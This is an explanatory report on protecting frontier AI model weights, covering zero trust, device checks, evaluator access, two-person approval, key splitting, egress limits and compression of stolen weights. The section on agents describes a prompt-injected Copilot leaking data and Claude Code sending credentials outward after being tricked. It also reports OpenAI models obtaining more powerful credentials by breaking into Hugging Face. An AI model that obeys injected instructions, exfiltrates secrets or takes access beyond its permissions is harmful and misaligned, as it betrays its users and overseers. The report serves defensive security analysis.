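Zero trust makes a stolen login less useful because the company's systems also check the device and circumstances behind each request. It also limits what any one account can access. Device checks supply much of the information used to decide whether to allow a request. Together they can stop an impostor who uses a valid credential on an unapproved machine, but they do little against someone whose account, laptop and permissions are all legitimate.

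### No trust for being on the right network

Companies traditionally put a firewall around an internal network and trusted whatever was inside it. *BeyondCorp* (2014), an early paper on Google's version of zero trust, explains that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach internal systems fairly easily. Google decided to do without a privileged network and began moving its internal applications onto the internet, where access depends on the user and the device, regardless of whether the employee is in the office or a café.

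NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* defines zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding each access request accurately, and granting only the privileges the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised." Under zero trust, the company secures all traffic, even inside its own buildings. It grants access for one session at a time, and access to one system doesn't give access to another. Each decision depends on the current state of the user, the device and their surroundings, and the company keeps reviewing it during the session.

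NIST compares the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security counts as trusted. Zero trust is meant to shrink that area by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects. In the login chain described earlier, the cluster and the weight store mostly rely on the identity provider's check, whereas under zero trust each would make its own.

### One request to load the weights

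Suppose a researcher wants to run a job that loads an unreleased model. In NIST's design, her request would go roughly like this:

1. Request. Software on her laptop contacts a gateway in front of the cluster, which NIST calls a policy enforcement point. There should be no way to reach the cluster without passing one.
2. Evidence. The gateway forwards the request to the policy engine, the component that decides. The engine collects the signals in the table below and looks up the requirements for this resource.
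3. Decision. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs the result. The rules may also call for something more, such as another touch of her security key.
4. Connection. After an approval, a component called the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and has the gateway open a path from her laptop to the cluster.
5. Review. If the evidence changes during the session, for instance because her laptop reports malware, the administrator can close the path.

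| Type of signal | Example for this request | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| User: role | Researcher on this model's team | Identity system |
| User: login | Security key touched 40 seconds ago | Identity provider |
| User: permission | Unexpired grant for this model | Access-request system |
| Device: identity | Laptop the company assigned to her | Certificate and inventory |
| Device: state | Encrypted disk, current patches | Software on the laptop |
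| Context: time and place | Tuesday afternoon, usual city | Network logs |
| Context: history | Similar jobs earlier this month | Activity logs |
| Context: threats | No known attack on her software | Outside warning services |

A company can require every signal to pass, or have the engine add up a score and compare it with a threshold. Scores are more flexible, but they let strong evidence of one kind make up for missing evidence of another. Suppose the user signals are worth up to 50 points, the device 30 and the context 20, and the threshold is 70. An impostor with a stolen live session and an internet connection in the employee's home city could reach 70 on a laptop the company has never seen. The engine should refuse any request for model weights from an unknown device, whatever the score.

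The engine can also consider an account's recent history. NIST gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. Each request looks fine on its own, but an engine that keeps a count could raise an alert when the total passes 100. This would help less with weights, because the thief needs only one model, and a researcher may load that model every day.

NIST also notes that a checkpoint can't apply rules to anything that happens beyond it. In this example, the gateway approves the start of the job, which then runs under a service account with the weights in memory. The gateway can't restrict what the code does with the weights, so another control has to stop any attempt to send them elsewhere.

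The policy engine also needs protection. An administrator who can edit its rules can let anybody in, and an attacker who reads the rules learns which accounts are worth stealing. NIST recommends logging and auditing every change, and giving as few people as possible access to the rules.

### How much zero trust does each security level require?

RAND borrows its zero trust requirements from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) describes four stages. The third column of the table below summarizes what CISA expects a company to know about its devices at each stage. The last column gives RAND's own example deadlines for security updates on employees' devices.

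| RAND level | CISA stage | Knowledge of devices | Time to install updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Little or none | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Initial | Devices report their own state, with limited enforcement | 7 days |
| SL3 | Advanced | Company verifies the state when a device first connects | 2 days for critical updates |
| SL4 | Optimal | Company verifies the state continuously | As at SL3 |

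SL1 requires almost nothing here, since it calls only for "Traditional", CISA's name for the starting point. From SL2, a device that misses its deadline loses access. At SL3, devices must comply with the company's security policies to join the network, and personal phones must either stay off it or meet a similar standard. SL5 adds no further stage because the lower levels already reach the top of CISA's scale. Several of RAND's experts named zero trust among the most important fundamentals at SL2 and above.

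In addition to zero trust, RAND requires anyone who reads the weights directly at SL3 to work on an isolated network. NIST considers a similar rule, which would allow access only from a connected terminal, and calls it disproportionately restrictive "in the majority of cases." Frontier weights seem to be an exception, because only a few dozen people need to read them, whereas zero trust developed in companies with thousands of applications and a mobile workforce.

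### Has zero trust reduced breaches?

There is little evidence that zero trust has reduced breaches. NIST bases its case on the design and gives no breach figures. Google has described its system in detail, but its papers mostly report operational results. For example, *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that better device records increased the share of the company's devices with the latest security patches. That should prevent some intrusions, but the paper doesn't estimate how many.

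Google's record of no known account takeovers doesn't show what zero trust adds either. The company was using both security keys and BeyondCorp by then, and the keys are the more obvious explanation for a fall in phishing.

The best-known comparison, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022*, put the average cost of a breach at about $4.2 million for organizations with zero trust and $5.1 million for those without. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. More importantly, every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the figures can't show whether zero trust prevents them. Organizations that adopt zero trust may also be better run in other ways, which could explain their lower costs.

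The case for zero trust therefore rests on reasoning about how it works, as the case for security keys largely does. That reasoning is convincing for accounts that can't reach the weight store, since stealing one doesn't give an attacker access to the store. It is harder to say how often a policy engine would correctly refuse an intruder who has stolen an account that does have access.

### What can a laptop prove about itself?

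Device posture is the measured state of a device. *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) mentions the operating system version, the patches on critical software and whether the disk is encrypted. Osborn and colleagues add the results of the last security scan and a list of installed software. At the time, Google's inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day.

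Google turns these measurements into a trust tier for each device and sets a minimum tier for each resource. A laptop that lacks some minor patches might drop to a middle tier. An infected laptop might reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one might reach nothing. Osborn and colleagues say changes usually reach the gateways in less than a second.

Many of the measurements come from software running on the device they describe, so malware that controls the operating system can report current patches and a clean scan. The device's identity may also be false. Smallstep's *Core Concepts*, documentation from a company that sells device-identity products, points out that an inventory doesn't stop a machine from giving another machine's serial number.

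| Question | What the device can claim | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine is this? | Its serial number | A key in its security chip, certified by the manufacturer |
| Does the company own it? | Very little | The company's own inventory |
| Did it start with approved software? | A version number | Startup measurements signed by the chip |
| Is it patched? | A list of installed updates | A scan from outside, which sees only part of the machine |
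| Is malware running? | An antivirus report | Nothing reliable |
| Is the right person using it? | The name of the logged-in user | A fingerprint or a touch of a security key |

A company can catch some false reports by comparing sources. Google (2019) describes checking what it observes about a device against its records. Google also gives each device a certificate. Osborn and colleagues explain that if the same certificate turns up on a second machine, the system detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the trust level of both machines. But an intruder who can copy a certificate may be able to copy the other identifiers too.

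Hardware attestation replaces some of these claims with proof from a security chip. When the laptop starts, each piece of startup software computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The chip combines each new fingerprint with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint)

Software that loads later can add to this record but can't erase what came before. To check the laptop, the company's server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with its stored value. The server then compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. (Data centers can check AI chips in a related way.)

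The proof covers only how the laptop started, so a program that takes over the browser an hour later doesn't change the startup record. A posture check would probably have passed the CircleCI engineer's infected laptop too, since its antivirus software hadn't detected the malware.

Coverage is also uneven in practice. King and colleagues noted in 2018 that Linux had no built-in way to prevent malware, which matters for AI companies because so many researchers use Linux. They call full, uniform deployment "a mythical state" and recommend giving every exception an end date. Google also allows a grace period for installing minor patches. A company could reasonably refuse both exceptions and grace periods for the few laptops that give access to weights.

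### LastPass and the engineer's home computer

A check on the device could have prevented the 2022 theft from LastPass. An intruder first compromised a software engineer's company laptop and took source code and some encrypted credentials from a development environment. To reach customers' backups, the intruder also needed keys that only four of the company's engineers could access.

The intruder targeted one of the four engineers at home. The engineer's personal computer ran media software with a known flaw. RAND notes that a patch had existed for more than two years. The intruder used the flaw to install a program that recorded keystrokes, and captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed multifactor authentication. With that password, the intruder opened the engineer's corporate vault and found the keys to the company's cloud storage. According to LastPass, the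 valid credentials made it hard to tell the intruder's activity from the engineer's. The intruder copied backups of customers' encrypted password vaults.

If the corporate vault had opened only on company laptops, the engineer would have had no reason to type the vault password on the home computer, which would probably have prevented this sequence of events. But a device check at the login page alone wouldn't have stopped the intruder after they had the storage keys, because a program can send such keys directly to the storage service. The storage service would also have needed to restrict which machines could use them.

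The first stage of the attack is less encouraging because it started on a company laptop. If the home computer had been useless to the intruder, they might have tried the engineer's work machine next. That machine was presumably better defended, but the intruder had already compromised a similar one. LastPass had also given very few people access, so the attacker could tell whom to target.

### Genuine laptops, false names

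North Korean IT workers get past device checks because the company sends them an approved device. A worker applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed American identity. The employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice plugs it in and lets the worker control it from abroad. The laptop is in the company's inventory, is fully patched, and connects from a plausible city. These workers are closer to authorized insiders than to impostors, because the employer issued the account to them, though under a false name.

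In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for running one of these laptop farms at her home. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in the house, and Chapman had sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced guilty pleas from five more people, in schemes that affected more than 136 companies. Two of the five had taken drug tests on the workers' behalf. In December 2025 Amazon said it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

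Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some take data. According to charges announced in June 2025, one scheme gave an overseas conspirator access to export-controlled technical files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No public case involves model weights.

Posture checks can sometimes find the remote-control software that the worker depends on. They are less useful if the accomplice connects a small device that relays the screen image and imitates a keyboard, because the laptop detects only ordinary hardware. A security key doesn't solve the problem either, since the accomplice is there to touch it. Requiring new employees to collect their laptops in person would be a more direct obstacle.

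Limiting what new employees can reach also helps. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4, which gives new hires very limited access, sent a laptop to a new software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. The engineer turned out to be North Korean, and the laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security team cut it off about 25 minutes after the first alerts, and the company says no data was taken. A more patient worker could have avoided using malware and waited for a promotion that brought more access.

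### Contractors and outside evaluators

An AI company can choose its employees' laptops but usually not its contractors'. It may be unable to install its own software on contractors' laptops, in which case it has no good evidence about whether they are secure. NIST suggests giving visitors and service technicians internet access while hiding internal systems from them. That doesn't work for an outside evaluator who has to examine an unreleased model.

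Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defense think tank RUSI with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They distinguish three levels of evaluator access: only querying the model, partial access to its internals, and full access, including the weights. Two of the risks they list, theft of an evaluator's credentials and access that stays open after the evaluation ends, apply at almost any level.

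Shared accounts make both risks worse. If five evaluators use one login, the company can't tell which of them made a request, and it can't remove one without disrupting the other four. The account also has no normal pattern of behavior to compare against. RAND prohibits shared accounts even at SL1. The concern has some real-world basis, since the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission relied partly on a contractor's access.

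Hurel and colleagues propose mostly ordinary remedies. Evaluators would use hardware security keys, get only the access their task needs, and have to pass an assessment of their own security before starting. Their credentials would expire automatically, and somebody would look for dormant accounts and work through a checklist when a contract ends.

Automatic expiry is probably the most valuable of these, because it works even if everyone forgets to remove access. Suppose an evaluation takes three weeks and the company reviews outside accounts once a year. A forgotten account could keep its access for almost a year after the evaluation ends. If access expires after 30 days, the account keeps it for only nine extra days.

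Hurel and colleagues don't measure how well any of this works. Their example of lingering access is weak because it concerns a different mistake, a folder that one of Anthropic's contractors left open to the public. Their risk ratings also oddly treat lingering access as a high risk where evaluators can modify a model, but as not applicable where evaluators can only read its internals. Lingering access surely matters for theft in the second case too, since one forgotten read permission would be enough to copy the weights.

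NIST warns that separate accounts for contractors employed by a partner company quickly become hard to manage. It suggests linking the two companies' identity systems, so that the partner vouches for its own people. A contractor who leaves the partner then loses access everywhere at once, provided the partner closes the account promptly. But the AI company now relies on the partner's login security as well as its own. RAND's SL3 would require the partner's login security to match the AI company's, and would bar outside services from accessing the weights.

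The developer can avoid some of these problems by lending evaluators managed laptops or offering a virtual desktop that sends only a picture of the screen. A virtual desktop limits what an infected laptop can copy, but it still needs a strong login, as UNC1549's intrusion through a supplier's desktop showed. For full access to weights, it seems safest for evaluators to work inside the developer's environment.

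### Agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent that works for an employee often runs on the employee's laptop with the employee's credentials. Its requests come from a familiar account on a healthy device, so the policy engine may be unable to distinguish them from the employee's own. If the employee has permission to read the weights, so does the agent.

An attacker who can influence an AI agent may not need to steal a credential. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's files and messages. As Hurel and colleagues describe, an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and leak private data. Zero trust checks would have passed the request because the user's login and laptop were in order and Copilot had permission to read the data.

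NIST anticipated a version of this problem in software that administers security systems, and its discussion applies just as well to a researcher's coding agent. An attacker might trick the agent into a task that the attacker has no permission to perform, or steal the agent's credentials. Agents may also face weaker login requirements than people do, such as an API key instead of multifactor authentication. NIST called the question of how agents should authenticate "an open issue."

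The first step is to give each agent its own identity. An existing standard for exchanging access tokens allows a single token to name both the employee and the agent acting for them. The policy engine can then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the employee, and the company can shut the agent down without locking the employee out. An action such as requesting access to the weight store could still require the employee to touch a security key. The employee would need to see what the touch approves, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them.

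Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a credential the agent leaks. They help less once someone can read the weights from inside a data center. At 100 gigabits per second, which data-center networks can reach, copying Kimi K3's weights to another machine would take just over two minutes, so a credential that lasts an hour would leave plenty of time to copy them.

Narrow permissions therefore matter more than short-lived ones. For example, an agent that runs tests on a model overnight needs to start approved test jobs and read the scores, but it doesn't need to open the weight files or change the code that loads them. With only the permissions it needs, it can't hand over the weights, however long its credential lasts or whoever is giving it instructions. It could still find a more powerful credential, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company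 also has to keep other people's credentials off the machines where agents run.

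## Does requiring a second person stop the theft?

Requiring a second person's approval usually stops a thief who controls only one account. It is one of the few controls that hinder authorized insiders as well as people using stolen accounts. But the approver must be independent of the requester and understand the request, and nobody should be able to bypass the rule.

### From request to log

Under multi-party authorization, the system refuses to carry out a sensitive action until two or more people have approved it. Suppose a researcher has to open a model's weights to find out why a training run failed. A well-designed system would handle her request roughly like this:

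1. Request. The researcher has no standing permission to read the weights. She asks for access to this one model and touches her security key.
2. Reason. She explains why she needs it, ideally with a link to the fault report so that the approver can check.
3. Approval. A colleague who knows the work reads the request and approves or refuses it from their own account, with their own key. The system doesn't let anyone approve their own request.
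4. Grant. The system lets her account read the weights for, say, four hours, then withdraws the permission.
5. Log. The system records the request, the reason, the approver and what she did, in a file that neither of them can edit.

An impostor using her account would have to invent a reason that convinces someone who may sit next to her. If she were the thief, she would have to record a false statement under her own name. But the approval doesn't control what either of them does during those four hours.

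A company can also require a second person to approve code changes. The approver can often make a better-informed decision than when approving access, because they can see what will run instead of having to trust a person for a few hours.

### Splitting a key

In the steps above, software counts the approvals, so anyone who can alter the software can alter the count. The company can avoid this by encrypting the weights and splitting the decryption key into shares held by different people. In a two-of-three scheme, any two of the three holders can rebuild the key, but one alone can't. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979.

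Suppose the key is 7. The company picks another secret number at random, say 3, and adds it to the key once for Ana's share, twice for Ben's and three times for Chloe's. Ana gets 10, Ben gets 13 and Chloe gets 16. Ana and Chloe know that they are two steps apart and that their shares differ by 6, so each step is 3. One step back from Ana's 10 is 7, the key. Ana can't work this out alone, because her 10 could also come from a key of 2 and a step of 8. (Real keys are enormous numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives away nothing at all.)

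No administrator can bypass a split key, and the company can still open the files if one person loses a share. However, a split key doesn't record why it was used, and it doesn't expire. Once two people have rebuilt it, whoever controls the machine they used can keep a copy. More complex schemes avoid this by having each person's device do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place.

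None of these schemes protects the weights after decryption, and a model that serves customers stays decrypted in memory all day. Key splitting therefore suits rare operations, such as restoring a backup, better than a researcher's daily access.

### Who uses it?

RAND introduces multi-party authorization at SL3. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can force a change through, edit the files directly or exploit a flaw in the approval system. Several people must approve each copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

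Thiergart and colleagues adapt two controls from NIST's catalog for their draft SL5 standard. One of them, dual authorization (AC-3(2)), requires two authorized people to approve selected commands, especially those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. The company can enforce it with a split key or an approval workflow. At least one of the two people must belong to the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff.

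PE-2(3), a physical access control, requires two authorized people to be present at all times in areas with a network path to the protected models, and an escort for everyone else. This covers actions that approval software can't detect, such as someone pulling a drive out of a server.

Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody at an AI company have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. According to the post, big technology companies already worked this way and small AI companies could too.

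Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system the company built for its own weights. To get access, an employee must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's AccessManager, described earlier, requires more than one approver.

Anthropic claims only that its system makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. At the time, it did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists better protection against such insiders as future work.

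Google has published more about how its controls work. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by its engineers, recommends multi-party authorization for sensitive operations. A system called Binary Authorization for Borg checks that a second engineer has reviewed a program's code before the program can run in Google's data centers. Google designed that system mainly to protect users' data, so it isn't direct evidence of how the company guards Gemini's weights.

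### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has struggled to implement a two-person rule. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The Department of Defense Inspector General puts the number of documents taken at about 1.5 million.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee that June that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. About 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access, according to The Washington Times (2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that the two people might need comparable authority and experience. That is sensible because a junior colleague may not feel able to refuse or may not understand what the other person is doing.

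By June 2015 the NSA had reported completing 34 of its 40 post-Snowden measures. The inspector general examined seven of the 40 in 2016 and found that the agency had implemented only two effectively. It had partly implemented two others, including two-person control of data centers and machine rooms. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three. The NSA had also meant to reduce the number of people with privileged access, but it didn't know how many it had started with, and the number rose.

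Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms that still lacked proper two-person controls. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) describes the same shortcoming. An AI company should find two-person controls easier to enforce because it has far fewer rooms and administrators, but it should test them in practice and not rely on a report that the work is complete.

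Snowden's case also shows why the credentials used for the two approvals have to be hard to share. According to an NSA memo that became public in February 2014, a colleague typed a password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, he could have given both approvals himself in a system that accepted passwords as approval.

### How much does a second person reduce the risk?

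As calculated earlier, if fifty people each have an independent 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is 22%. If a theft needs two compromised people, we subtract the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.995^50 − 50 × 0.005 × 0.995^49 ≈ 2.6%

Requiring a second person cuts the risk to about an eighth if the thief has to obtain each approval separately. However, an attacker who compromises the identity provider can log in as any two employees. If a shared failure like this has a 2% chance each year, the total yearly risk rises from 2.6% to 1 − (1 − 0.026) × (1 − 0.02), or about 4.5%.

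However, two compromises in the same year may not overlap. An account compromised in February is no use to an attacker who takes over a second one in October if the company ended the first compromise in March. If each compromise lasts 30 days and begins at a random time in the year, any two have about a 16% chance of overlapping.

| What the thief needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| One compromised person | 22% |
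| Two in the same year | 2.6% |
| Two in the same year, or a shared failure | 4.6% |
| Two at the same time | 0.5% |
| Two at the same time, or a shared failure | 2.5% |

These inputs are illustrative. If compromises go unnoticed for a year, as in the espionage campaign Mandiant described, almost any two will overlap and the benefit of timing disappears.

Shared failures matter more than the number of approvers. Requiring a third approver would lower the 4.6% to about 2.2%, but no number of approvers could bring it below 2%. Google's engineers note in their book that if everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed workstation, an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. They suggest an extra approval from a separately managed device, such as a locked-down phone.

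An attacker can sometimes get every required approval by breaking into one organization. In March 2022, hackers stole about $600 million from the Ronin cryptocurrency network, which required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys and still had an old permission to sign for the holder of a fifth. The hackers got all five approvals by breaking into Sky Mavis.

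### Approval without reading

The calculation also assumes that an honest colleague always refuses a thief's request. Suppose the colleague instead approves one request in ten, because they are busy or trust the name on it. A thief with one account then doesn't need to compromise anyone else, and the annual risk rises from 2.6% to 4.6% even without a shared failure. If the thief can ask five colleagues in turn, the chance that at least one approves is 41%, and the annual risk is about 11%. A refusal should therefore alert the security team as well as end the request.

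Little public data exists on how carefully people at AI companies read these requests. Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't give the share that approvers refuse. The closest evidence may come from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 3,563 doses that required such a check at a children's hospital. Only 1% got an independent check. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

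The comparison with nurses is imperfect because nurses are looking for honest mistakes. Approvers at an AI company probably face a harder task, because nearly all the requests they see are legitimate and a thief's request will look much like the rest. A company could occasionally send approvers fake requests that they should reject, and measure how many they approve. These tests would also give approvers a reason to keep reading the requests.

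### Approval without understanding

Even a careful approver may not see what a piece of code does. RAND gives the example of a function that reads a single weight at a given position, which looks harmless but can copy the whole model if someone runs it enough times. A function that runs the model and scores its output by any formula the engineer chooses can also leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn more generally of "composition attacks", which combine individually authorized operations. An approver who sees one request at a time would have trouble noticing these.

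Code review also misses flaws that nobody has tried to hide. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better.

Sometimes the approval screen shows false information. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers had compromised a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's signing software and altered the web page the signers used. The signers used their genuine keys to sign what looked like a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the hackers control of the wallet.

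People who approve access to weights need to see a trustworthy description of the action on a device that the requester can't influence. Simple permitted actions also help, because a request like "Run this approved test on this model" is much easier to judge than 400 lines of new code.

### Collusion and favors

An insider can get around the rule by recruiting a colleague. This is risky, since the colleague may report them, and a state that has placed or bribed one employee would need to find another. But the colleague doesn't have to know about the theft. Someone at Google allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him while he was absent. Approving a friend's request without asking questions is a smaller favor than that.

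NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. The system could also choose the approver at random. If it picks from 49 colleagues and one is the insider's accomplice, the accomplice has about a 2% chance of being chosen for any given request. But most of the 49 may know little about the work. If it picks from the nine other people on the insider's team, the approver will understand the request better, but an accomplice on the team has an 11% chance of being chosen. A company could require one approver from the team and another from the security staff.

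### Administrators and emergency accounts

Whoever administers the approval system can usually add an approver, lengthen a grant or turn off the two-person rule. Changing these settings should therefore require a second person's approval. Administrators also shouldn't control the identity provider, because then one person could create both accounts needed for an approval. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

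An attacker can also get around the two-person rule by using a service account, because nobody approves each run of a training job that loads the weights. RAND's requirement that two people approve changes to sensitive code partly addresses this. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic is reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can access weights or customer data.

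Companies create break-glass accounts because the normal controls can fail. In October 2021, a faulty change disconnected Facebook's data centers for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it, and physical security slowed the people sent to repair the equipment. If the identity provider fails, nobody can request or approve anything, so somebody needs another way in.

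However, an account that works without approval is an obvious target for a thief. Google's engineers recommend restricting emergency access to the few people who keep services running, monitoring it closely and testing it regularly. They also suggest allowing it only from certain secure rooms. A company could split the account's password between two safes with different custodians, alert the whole security team whenever anyone uses the account, and change the password afterwards.

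A break-glass account also doesn't need permission to read weights. In an emergency, engineers can generally restart servers or repair the login system without copying a model. NIST cautions that dual authorization can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response, but a company that went a few hours without access to weight files would mostly lose money and research time. At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to recover the keys. A company that lost its keys under this policy would lose those copies of the model, but it might reasonably prefer that to having them stolen.

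### The cost in research speed

Requiring a second person's approval delays the researcher and interrupts the approver. If fifty people each make two requests a day and a proper reading takes five minutes, approvers spend more than eight hours a day in total on reviews. RAND's SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND says may cause a significant delay. RAND's experts disagreed most about high-level measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration or culture.

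Routine code review suggests that the delay from requiring a second person can be tolerable. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that the median review at Google took less than four hours from start to finish. But the median change was only 24 lines long, and engineers can usually work on something else while they wait. A researcher whose experiment has crashed on thousands of expensive chips may not be able to switch to other work.

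The most promising way to save time is to require fewer approvals. If most researchers use restricted tools that can't reveal the weights, only unusual work needs a second person. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in the part of the network that holds the weights and require all code that runs there to be tested and signed. They allow quick experiments elsewhere without full human review. Reviewers should also read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Making each approval last longer saves time too, but it leaves more time for theft, and even an hour is enough to copy the weights inside a data center.

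Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. It says its review rules don't significantly slow its engineers, but hasn't published measurements to support this. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can't reliably identify illegitimate requests. InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which a tricked employee told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic itself plans for the possibility that a compromised agent will introduce malicious code. If the same model writes and approves a change, one successful manipulation could supply both approvals, so changes to code that can reach the weights should still need two people.

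## Can weights be made hard to copy even for someone with access?

Ideally, researchers and customers could run a model without anyone being able to read out its weights, just as people can use a security key without seeing the secret inside. Current hardware can't fully do this, partly because frontier weights take up a terabyte or more and have to be spread over many chips. But a company can restrict what people do with the weights, limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them, and prevent every account from accessing the decryption key. These controls also work against an insider whose login and approval are genuine.

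### RAND's permitted interfaces

Restricting access to the weights is pointless if there are stray copies elsewhere. At SL3, RAND requires the company to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do no less sensitive work. Researchers can no longer copy them to another server, as SL2 allows. They have to use one of three kinds of interface:

- Reviewed functions. The security team approves a short list of functions that would be hard to abuse. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For fine-tuning, one function runs data through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another passes corrections back through it. Neither returns the weights.
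- Any code, little output. Researchers can run whatever they like on a server that holds the weights, but very little data can leave it. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example.
- Any code, in a closed room. Researchers can see as much output as they want on an isolated network, but can't carry devices in or out. A thief would be limited to memory and paper.

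RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 1% limit, because 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 43% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at 4 bits per number. One dishonest researcher would need more than a century to copy that model, but someone who could use all 50 quotas would need only 28 months. The company therefore needs to cap total output as well as the output of each account.

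### How much time does an output limit buy?

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. If the thief can first shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes about 14 hours.

| Limit on output | One terabyte | Shrunk sixteenfold |
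|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 18 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance and nobody notices. A limit in the middle of the table mainly gives the company more time to respond to an alert. At the slowest rate, the model would be obsolete long before the thief had a complete copy.

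RAND's SL3 limit applies only to some interfaces. SL4 uses hardware to limit every connection out of the protected system, for example with a low-capacity cable. An attacker who takes over a server can change its software settings, but not the capacity of a cable. RAND suggests a total limit of about 5% of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a thief would need 15 months to copy the weights if they could be compressed sixteenfold, or ten weeks if they could be compressed a hundredfold.

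The right output limit depends on how small a useful copy of the weights can be. RAND advises companies to act as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. One reason is that many models consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might be dangerous by itself. RAND also warns that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced a form of this approach, "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold its weights. It said the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. Anthropic lists these controls among its protections against non-state attackers. They could delay a thief by hours or by years, depending on the rate at which they let data leave.

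### How small can a stolen copy be?

A thief can compress a model more aggressively than a company would for its own use, because the thief doesn't need the compressed version to run efficiently and can repair some of the damage later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per number to about 1.15 and then repaired it. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The researchers call this sixteenfold compression, but their figures put it closer to fourteenfold.

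The evidence for larger models is weaker. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that large models may be easier to compress, because a 70-billion-parameter model's weights changed little even at 160-fold compression, but they didn't test the compressed model's performance. It is therefore sensible to plan for sixteenfold compression of a frontier model, though it has not been established.

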